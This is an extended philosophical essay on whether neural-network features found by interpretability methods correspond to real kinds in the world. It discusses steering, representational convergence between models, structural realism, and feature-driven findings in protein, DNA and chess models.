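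$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_{\text{John}} + \big(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{Mary}} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{John}}\big)\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{John}} + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{John}} + \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{w}$$

The activity along **w** rises from 0 to 1, and the answer changes. The direction **v** gets the right information from **u** and the right effect from **w**, but the network never connects the two. Patching either **u** or **w** alone would do nothing, because later layers ignore **u** and both texts have the same value along **w**.

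Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in GPT-2 Small, both on a task much like the example and in factual recall. They also used earlier work on which parts of the network mattered to find a direction for the first task that did not have the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it includes some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also think the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

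The first point seems fair. Most directions probably have some component that later layers ignore, and this alone doesn't make an explanation wrong. But the reply doesn't change the arithmetic. The dispute is about how often the problem arises, and it should arise most often when researchers search for a direction by maximising its effect. Researchers did not choose the emotion vectors or the bridge feature this way.

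Ordinary steering has a simpler version of the same weakness. Adding **w** to the activations would change the answer, even though **w** is never active on ordinary text. Exchanging two existing values, as in the spider experiment, is safer because it does nothing if neither concept is active. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanges mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly active.

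A feature can also be active during a task that doesn't use it. The same researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the "Spanish" direction was active whatever the task. When they exchanged it for "French", Claude identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The model evidently had the information in another form, which it used for those tasks. So a network may compute with a feature in one task but not in another.

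Ablation is the natural check, since removing a feature that the network uses should make some difference. In Qwen, Nanda and his students found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" that were active on ambiguous sentences. When they steered against these tokens, the model missed puns it usually caught, but ablating the tokens had little effect. The network may have a backup mechanism, or strong steering may just be breaking something, a possibility Nanda says is always hard to rule out.

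### A phlogiston feature

Steering therefore gives strong evidence that a direction has effects and, with controls like these, fairly good evidence that the network normally uses it. It can also support a claim about what a feature represents. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for every question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A direction that only made the model more likely to say "China" would not do this. The natural explanation is that the direction represents the country and that different parts of the model use it for different purposes. Across all the concepts tested, including months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and were most reliable for countries.

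Steering is much weaker evidence that the thing a feature represents exists. A model trained on old chemistry books would probably have a phlogiston feature. Researchers could swap it for the feature of another substance, and the model's answers would change systematically. The feature could pass every test in this section, including the one that the "China" feature passed, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

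Hacking's argument works for electrons because physicists sprayed the things whose existence was in question. Someone who steers a network manipulates the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing. If entity realism is right, we should believe in the vehicle, at least where the controls are good. But Anthropic did not manipulate the Golden Gate Bridge when it steered feature 34M/31164353, so Hacking's argument does not show that the feature refers to the bridge.

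The exception is a feature that represents something inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the question, it reported a thought about lightning and didn't mention lightning anywhere else in its answer. The researchers had created what the model reported, so they knew the report was correct. In another test, they added nothing and started the model's answer for it with a claim to have noticed a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The "elephant" direction had already been active while the model read the question, so this may not have been a guess.

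## Does agreement between independently trained networks show that features match real kinds?

Comparing many networks might show whether their features stand for anything outside them, which steering a single network can't do. Suppose networks with different designs and training data all learn to sort things in the same way. This would be an odd coincidence if the categories were products of each network alone. The natural explanation is that the categories exist in the world and the networks learned them.

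Scientists do treat agreement between independent methods as evidence that something is real. Perrin's case for atoms was persuasive partly because several unrelated ways of counting molecules gave about the same number. If atoms did not exist, there would have been no reason to expect the results to agree.

For networks, the conclusion would be about *real kinds*, groupings that reflect how things are and not only how people find it convenient to sort them. Gold is the standard example, because all samples of gold share an atomic structure that explains their colour and weight. The contents of a desk drawer are not a real kind. (The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, but a similar argument could apply to it.)

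### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the world that casts them. The paper links this idea to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth.

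We can't compare two networks' activations number by number, since the networks may have different dimensions and nothing ties the first number in one to the first number in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared how each network arranges the same items. The similarity of items *i* and *j* in a network *f* is the product $f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)$. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the *k* items most similar to item *i* in network A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for network B. The alignment score over *n* items is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

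$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Researchers compared a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model the captions of those images.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to each other than those that did badly. Language models trained only on text also aligned more closely with vision models when they were better at predicting text. However, the alignment score between language and vision models only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

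They also explain why convergence might happen. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They work out one idealised case in detail. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one image and one caption. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, its similarities approach

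$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction is greater than 1 when two observations occur together more often than they would by chance. Because each image and each caption belongs to exactly one event, the probabilities are the same for images, captions and events. A network trained only on images and a network trained only on captions therefore learn the same similarities.

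Real images and captions don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no caption conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that an image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect convergence only to the extent that the two kinds of data share information, and they don't expect it from systems built for one narrow purpose.

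Even in the ideal case, the networks converge only on which events tend to occur together. They may still differ in how they represent what the events are or what causes them. Huh and colleagues add that an "event" could be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. A constructive empiricist could accept the whole derivation, since it concerns patterns in what we observe.

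### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a similar idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. He conjectures that a few high-level variables summarise most of what matters for predicting the physical world, that these are roughly the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at them. For example, we can make most predictions about a gas from its volume, energy and number of particles, without tracking every molecule.

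Wentworth's mathematical version concerns a hidden variable Λ and two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$. He calls Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions, at least approximately. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. And we can work out Λ from either part alone:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda) \qquad\qquad \Lambda = g_1(X_1) = g_2(X_2)$$

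The bias of a coin is a natural latent for two long runs of tosses. We can estimate the bias fairly accurately from either run, and once we know it, the first run doesn't help us predict the second.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but one uses a natural latent Λ and the other uses Λ′. The second agent can calculate Λ′ from either $X_1$ or $X_2$. Given Λ, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the results of the two calculations are too. But the results are always the same, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So Λ determines Λ′, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that Λ′ determines Λ.

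This result is strong because it holds however either agent works inside. But it shows only that agents who use natural latents for the same data will agree about them, not that most human concepts are natural latents. Whether a concept is a natural latent depends on what we choose as $X_1$ and $X_2$. If they are two chemistry textbooks from 1800, the caloric theory may meet both conditions quite well, because it explains why the books resemble each other and a reader could recover it from either one. Two networks trained on such books would have good reason to agree about caloric, even though it doesn't exist.

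### The same features in different models

Alignment scores compare whole arrangements of items, but some researchers have looked for individual parts that match across networks. Huh and colleagues cite the discovery of "Rosetta Neurons", individual neurons in different vision models that respond to the same visual patterns.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAE dictionaries from different language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They then checked whether features that lay close together in one dictionary had partners that lay close together in the other. The arrangements were much more alike than under random pairing, especially in the middle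 layers. The same was true of groups of features on a single topic, such as emotions.

Lan and colleagues don't claim to have found the models' "true features". They left out features for punctuation and spaces, and pairs whose most strongly activating tokens shared no keyword. The filtering is reasonable, since many SAE features have no counterpart even in a second dictionary for the same model, but it means the result describes the features that match best. They also compared models from the same family, such as two sizes of Pythia or two versions of Llama, so the models were far from independent.

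### How much do the networks agree?

To interpret an alignment score, we need to know what score unrelated networks would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by shuffling the captions, so that each image had the wrong one, and recalculating the scores.

Two effects inflate the scores. Measures that compare all the similarities at once, rather than only nearest neighbours, give higher scores to networks with more dimensions even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Larger models usually have more dimensions and more layers, so both effects could make models appear to converge as they grow.

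Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each score *s*:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Here τ is a score that shuffled data would rarely exceed, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 still means perfect agreement. The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language ability and one popular measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. The better models agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues name this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student, and say it refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

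The neighbours may not be very close, though. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 images, so two networks might pick the same neighbour because nothing better was available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. With more to choose from, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car. The score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in larger collections, so the harder test doesn't fully explain the fall.

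Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models stayed the same as the collection grew if they always counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. More detailed captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100–250 words.

They also tested 55 language models and found that the newest ones no longer aligned better with vision as they improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions partly explain this, because Wikipedia's are short and often say little about the image. With careful descriptions written by people, the correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the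 Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's content seems to matter more than its length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical problems.

Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 images and ten neighbours. Their results therefore support the trend Huh and colleagues reported, but they don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

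A realist might accept these results. "Dog" and "bridge" are broad categories, and two networks could share such categories but represent different properties of their members. For example, one might represent a car's pose and another its model, which are equally real. If so, we should expect high agreement between categories and low agreement within them. The results do count against the stronger claim that all networks are converging on one representation.

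### One source or many?

Agreement between networks is good evidence that a feature matches a real kind only if the networks' errors are independent. Suppose a network has a 10% chance of learning some category that matches nothing real. If ten networks learn independently, the chance that all ten learn it is one in ten billion. If they all learn it from text by the same writers, the chance could still be 10%.

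Vision and language models look more independent than two language models do, but people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. Human influence can also extend to how models arrange colours. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and found much the same layout as in language models. Both layouts resemble a standard map of how people perceive colour. But human colour vision depends on three types of light-sensitive cell, so lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to us, and engineers design cameras to suit our eyes. The shared layout may therefore reflect human vision as much as light, and a network trained on full measurements of wavelength might arrange colours differently.

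The networks also learn in similar ways. Nearly all of them use gradient descent, often to predict missing pieces of their data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may also favour systems that seem human. Training affects the alignment scores. CLIP, a vision model that learned from images together with their captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did, and further training on image classification reduced its alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the score depends on the test data as well as the models, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

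Defenders of convergence can reply that shared data doesn't explain why better models agree more, since weak models often learn from similar data. But better models may pick up more of the patterns that people put into the data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need networks trained on data that people did little to select, and none of these studies used such data.

In the case of the bridge, agreement between vision and language adds some evidence that the feature matches a real thing. Cameras recorded light from the bridge, and people who saw it wrote about it, so the images and the text trace back to it by partly different routes. An error that exists only in text would not appear in photographs. But this helps only with things that people can photograph, which hardly anyone doubts exist, and not with something like caloric, which nobody has photographed.

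### What survived from Fresnel to Maxwell

A realist could also give up on kinds and claim only that the networks share a structure. The philosopher John Worrall proposed *structural realism* in 1989, partly in answer to the pessimistic argument from past theories. His main example is Fresnel's theory of light. When light strikes glass, some of it bounces off. If the light meets the surface at an angle *i* and continues inside the glass at an angle *r* (both measured from the perpendicular), then for light polarised in one particular direction the fraction reflected is

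$$R = \frac{\sin^2(i-r)}{\sin^2(i+r)}$$

For ordinary glass and *i* = 45°, *r* is about 28° and *R* is about 9%. Fresnel derived this formula by treating light as vibrations in an ether. Maxwell's theory, in its modern form, replaces the ether with electric and magnetic fields but gives exactly the same formula. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, and that we should expect to keep the structure of our own theories when they change.

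Alignment scores suit this view much better than they suit claims about single features. Suppose we rotate all of a network's activations by the same rotation **Q**. Every similarity stays the same:

$$(\mathbf{Q}f(x_i))\cdot(\mathbf{Q}f(x_j)) = f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)$$

The rotated network would therefore have a perfect alignment score with the original, although each neuron would respond to a different mixture of things. A high score means that two networks arrange items similarly, but it doesn't identify which directions in either network are units, so it can't show that another model has a counterpart of feature 34M/31164353.

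The structure that networks share is also looser than Fresnel's formula, which survived unchanged. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated which items are related from how far apart they are. It compared neighbours, and it also joined all the items in each network into a single tree with the smallest possible total length and counted the links that two trees shared. Larger models generally agreed more on both measures. This suggests that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods, whereas Gröger and colleagues had proposed that it was limited to them.

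You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between networks. Under a fairly strict rule, where a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to 0.39, the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Stricter rules reduced them to almost zero. Some fall was inevitable, and these figures suggest that the distances roughly agree. More importantly, the stricter the rule, the less the agreement grew with model size. Larger models seem to be converging on a pattern of connections but not on exact distances.

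Models may be more alike in how they use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens, the method behind the spider experiment, to vision models as well as language models. The word directions it finds in the two mostly match after a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the match covers more than which directions are neighbours. The researchers also took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to another model's representation of one region of an image. That model, which handles both images and text, then changed its answer about which object was there. This is better evidence about individual concepts than an alignment score, because each direction is tied to a word. But the second model had also learned from text, so the two were not fully independent.

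Some people who study neural networks don't see structure as something they discover. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five influential papers by the philosophical position they seemed to assume. Three fitted *structural idealism*, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions. None fitted structural realism. This is weak evidence about the field, because one person classified only five papers, and they did not include *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, an obvious candidate for structural realism. Culcu also counts one paper as idealist partly because it treats interpretability as serving human purposes, but a person can want an explanation for practical reasons and still think that the network found a real pattern.

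### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's earlier form of structural realism. If all we know about the world is that its parts stand in *some* relation with a certain structure, we know almost nothing except how many things there are. This is because in logic a relation can be any list of pairs, so if there are enough things, we can always write a list with the structure we want. Russell admitted that Newman was right.

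A small example shows what this means for networks. Suppose a vision network and two language networks each place four items along a line:

| Item | Vision network | Language network 1 | Language network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bay Bridge | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Cat | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Dog | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The vision network and language network 1 both put the bridges together and the animals together, so every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. With *k* = 1 their alignment score is therefore 1, although their distances differ. Language network 2 puts the Golden Gate Bridge next to the cat and the Bay Bridge next to the dog, so its score with the vision network is 0.

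If we ignore what the items are and compare only the structures, language network 2 matches the vision network exactly, because both have points at 0, 1, 7 and 9. Every distance agrees if we pair the photograph of the Bay Bridge with the caption about the cat, and the photograph of the cat with the caption about the Bay Bridge. Judged by structure alone, language network 2 is therefore the better match, even though it swaps the cat and the bridge.

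Alignment scores avoid this result because each caption has to stay with its own image. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test removes that restriction and measures how much agreement remains. For nearest neighbours, the average agreement after shuffling is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is a third in this example but only about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Lan and colleagues had no ready-made pairs of features, so they paired them by activity on the same text before comparing positions.

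So the agreement between networks isn't trivial. But it holds between photographs and captions that people paired, and the realist wants to make a claim about the things they depict. This brings back Newman's problem, because some relation among real animals trivially has the same structure as the networks' neighbourhoods. The realist has to name the relation to say anything substantial. It might be common ancestry, which biologists treat as marking real kinds, or similar appearance, or merely how often people mention two animals together.

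Structural realists often reply that only natural or causally important relations count. This seems reasonable, but we can't tell from the structure alone which relations those are. We would group two dogs together whether we went by ancestry, appearance or the stories they turn up in. But whales look like large fish and are more closely related to hippos, so where we put them depends on which relation we choose. If every network put whales next to sharks, the networks would agree perfectly, and we would still need anatomy and DNA to learn that whales are mammals.

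## Have features led researchers to facts about the world that were later confirmed?

Anatomy and DNA can settle where whales belong because they are evidence from outside the networks. Researchers can also use outside evidence to test a single feature. Suppose a feature is active on something nobody has labelled, a researcher uses this to make a guess about that thing, and an experiment or a separate database then supports the guess. The guess would be a novel prediction about the world rather than the network, like the bright spot in the shadow of Fresnel's disc.

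Most of the matches researchers report between features and biology are rediscoveries, in which a feature responds to a category biologists already had. A rediscovery is good evidence that a network has learned the category, but it doesn't show that features can lead researchers to new facts.

### Missing entries in a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. Each layer of the model has 320 neurons, and each autoencoder learned 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that curators have reviewed. The annotations mark parts of a protein such as binding sites and *domains*, which are sections with a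 recognisable structure or job.

They scored each match with

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of the feature's activity that falls on annotated amino acids, and recall is normally the share of annotated amino acids that the feature picks out. One feature is active on only two positions in a domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.011, so its score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a whole domain as found if the feature is correctly active anywhere in it, which raises this feature's score to 1. This is a sensible way to treat features that are more specific than the annotations, but it means that a high score doesn't show that a feature stands for the whole domain.

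By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched some annotation, covering up to 143 kinds, compared with at most 46 neurons, covering 15 kinds. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new dictionaries, no feature matched any of the Swiss-Prot concepts, although hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid. The protein features therefore evidently reflect something that ESM-2 learned. This control matters because Heap and colleagues found that features from random language models can have explanations that score about as well as those from trained ones.

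So far these are all rediscoveries. But some features were active on proteins that lacked the expected annotation. One of them, f/939, responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif that occurs in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, which combines several other databases, and found a reference to a Nudix motif. They found a missing annotation for another domain, peptidase S1, in the same way.

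These predictions were correct, and nobody had trained ESM-2 to make them. The facts were missing from one database, but InterPro already contained them, so they weren't new to biology. InterPro also recognises motifs largely from sequence patterns, which ESM-2 learned from too, so the check was only partly independent. The check confirmed that each protein has the motif or domain somewhere, not that the feature had marked the right place.

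A third feature could help identify unknown binding sites. It is active on a group of bacterial enzymes, most of which have no annotated binding sites. In one of these enzymes, the known sites are next to the positions where the feature is active. Simon and Zou used this to propose sites in the others for a sugar compound and for magnesium. They say these proposals need further work to validate.

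Simon and Zou say that apparent false positives often turn out to be missing annotations, but they give examples rather than a rate. To estimate the rate, someone would have to check a random sample of the unlabelled proteins that activate features.

### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

Some viruses that infect bacteria insert their DNA into the bacterium's genome, where it is called a *prophage*. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers (*Interpreting Evo 2*). One feature, f/19746, was active on known prophages and on short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store elsewhere in their genomes as part of their defences. This suggests that the feature is related to the DNA's viral origin and not only to how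 a prophage sits among bacterial genes.

Like most of the protein features, this one matched a category that biologists had already defined. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features from the Evo models and ranks them by how accurately they classify known genomic concepts. This ranking will favour rediscoveries, because a feature for something biologists haven't described would have no matching concept to be scored against.

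Other researchers have since tested the prophage feature on a wider set of genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, reports that the feature activated cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but was noisy or activated in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A neural network classifier that used Evo 2 scored 0.680. So the label is roughly right, but the model appears to contain information about prophages that the feature misses, just as Gemma's "starts with S" feature missed information the model had about the first letter of "short".

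Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that this sort of unevenness is common. He says a network can track real regularities, but its competence is often spread over fragments that are each reliable only locally, and its representations often don't match the natural variables of the subject. A feature that works in some genomes and not in others could be one of these fragments. If so, f/19746 tracks something real, and "prophage" is only an approximate name for it.

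Researchers have also used a version of Evo 2 to design viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year. This confirms that the model's output can be good, but it doesn't test any feature, since a design can work whether or not anyone has correctly identified what goes on inside the model.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

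Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on DNA sequences that also recorded *methylation*, small chemical marks that affect which genes are active. It then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

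Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers identified what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The researchers then trained an SAE on the last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection, but nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

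To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers built a simple statistical classifier from measurements of fragment length. They began with seven measurements in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. With so many candidates and only 81 people, some measurements would look useful by luck, so the researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from a different study. They did the same with classifiers based on methylation and on the types of cell the fragments came from.

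The results use AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The test only weakly supports the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's, because the low end of the interval for fragment length is barely better than chance. The intervals for length and methylation overlap a good deal, so we can't be confident that length is the better predictor. The combined classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is some evidence that it isn't just detecting illness or damage to the nervous system in general.

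Even if the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's holds up, it may not reflect the disease itself. Goodfire's researchers say fragment length might instead correlate with something else, such as how the samples were collected. The second group of people makes a quirk of the first study a less likely explanation, since the two studies probably handled samples differently, but both studies could share a problem. Goodfire is less cautious on its *Life Sciences* page, where it calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. Prima Mente was also a client, and Goodfire's *Customer Story* lists the new biomarkers among the outcomes of its service.

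Fragment length seems a fair label for the nine features, and it is a real quantity that laboratories can measure. The claim that fragment length changes in Alzheimer's disease is uncertain. A feature can therefore refer to something real even if the discovery that people make with its help turns out to be false.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for ideas that human players don't have. They didn't start from a list of known concepts, so they could in principle find something that had no name.

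When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches many possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues compared the line it chose in a position with lines it had rejected. For each concept, they looked for a direction along which the network was more active throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones (or less active, if the plan was to avoid something). They kept the number of non-zero weights in each direction as small as possible. They guessed that such a direction represents the reason for the choice.

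This produced many candidates, some of which applied only to a single position. To remove these, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They trained this "student" on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. Students trained this way improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

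The second filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players, then found the main directions in each collection. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction **v** from a limited number of these:

$$\text{novelty} = \|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{human}}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{AlphaZero}}\|^2$$

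Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{human}}$ is the best approximation using directions from human games, and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{AlphaZero}}$ is the best using directions from AlphaZero's games. The score is positive when AlphaZero's games give the better approximation. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates after both filters.

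Schut and colleagues then worked with four leading grandmasters. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried to solve more positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. In one position, most players would take on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

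Of these cases, chess has the best claim to novelty. Strong players have studied the game for centuries, and the researchers could measure whether an idea already appeared in human play, though imperfectly, because players might understand an idea and rarely get the chance to use it. The new concepts mostly combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, so they are less foreign than the structures Boge had in mind when he described "Actually Smart Hans". But the grandmasters learned them from examples, so nobody had to find an English label for them.

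The outside check is weaker, because the grandmasters were scored on their agreement with AlphaZero. If AlphaZero had a habit that neither helped nor hurt its play, players could raise their scores by learning it. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so most of its choices are probably good, but a stricter test would use another strong engine or the results of games. Practice might also explain some of the improvement. The comparison with random positions addresses this for the student networks, but four players are too few to settle it for people.

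Chess, like Othello, is a game whose rules people invented. This makes what the grandmasters learned easier to check, but also a poor guide to whether features can reveal unknown causes in nature.

### Three things that scientists call a feature

The findings with the best outside support were the least new. The ones confirmed against the InterPro database were already in it, whereas no one has tested the binding sites and the Alzheimer's result has had only a small test. Some philosophers of science argued in 2024 that we should expect this pattern.

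They distinguished three things that scientists call a "feature". A *parametric* feature is something in the network, such as a direction or a neuron, which is what "feature" has meant here so far. A *diagnostic* feature is the pattern in the data that an interpretability method picks out as important. A *real-world* feature is a part or property of the system that scientists are studying. In an image classifier, the real-world feature might be an ear, and the diagnostic feature might be a pattern that looks like the ear but includes some of the background around it. For Alzheimer's, the nine SAE features are parametric and the pattern of fragment lengths is diagnostic. The real-world feature would be whatever process in the body changes those lengths, if there is one.

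Scientists who hope to make discoveries this way start from the first two kinds of feature, parametric and diagnostic, and infer the third. The philosophers object that one can find many parametric and diagnostic features for the same task, that these conflict with one another, and that each can be interpreted in several ways. In cosmology, for example, one analysis of networks that estimate properties of the universe pointed to the dense peaks in maps of matter, while another pointed to the empty voids. Scientists can use what they already know to choose between the options when they are rediscovering something, but when the finding is new, they lack the knowledge to justify a choice. The philosophers conclude that scientists should use features to generate ideas, not as evidence, and should be open about how they selected them.

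The premise about parametric features is well supported, since SAEs trained with different seeds often find different features. But these conflicts need not matter. If somebody retrained the SAE on Pleiades and got nine different features, all nine might still correlate with fragment length, and the researchers would have tested the same idea. Even diagnostic features that seem to conflict may be compatible, since the philosophers accept that peaks and voids could both contain useful information about the universe.

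Their conclusion fits how these researchers worked. Simon and Zou used f/939 to decide which protein to look up, and Goodfire's researchers describe interpretability as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first. In each case the evidence came from somewhere else. But "not as evidence" seems too strong as a permanent rule. Suppose researchers checked a hundred unlabelled proteins on which certain features were active, and independent evidence confirmed the motif in ninety. The next such protein would probably have the motif too. The features would then be evidence, as a new thermometer's readings are once people have compared it with other thermometers. This wouldn't help with a feature for something that no other method can detect.

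### Are probes aimed at the wrong target?

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues more generally against drawing conclusions about the world from a network's internals. He discusses what philosophers call *surrogative inference*, in which scientists reason about a model to learn about the thing it models. An engineer who tests a scale model of a bridge in a wind tunnel can reason this way because she knows which part of the model stands for which part of the real bridge.

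Many accounts of scientific representation require such a mapping. Others require only that scientists have a justified practice of drawing conclusions from the model. But even the more permissive account that Kieval examines in detail requires scientists to interpret the model's parts in light of what they know about its target, a step called *characterization*. Kieval thinks this step is generally missing when scientists use deep networks, because they just infer that the network's prediction is true. We could relax the requirements further and count this as surrogative inference, but then almost any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another would count, and the idea would become trivial.

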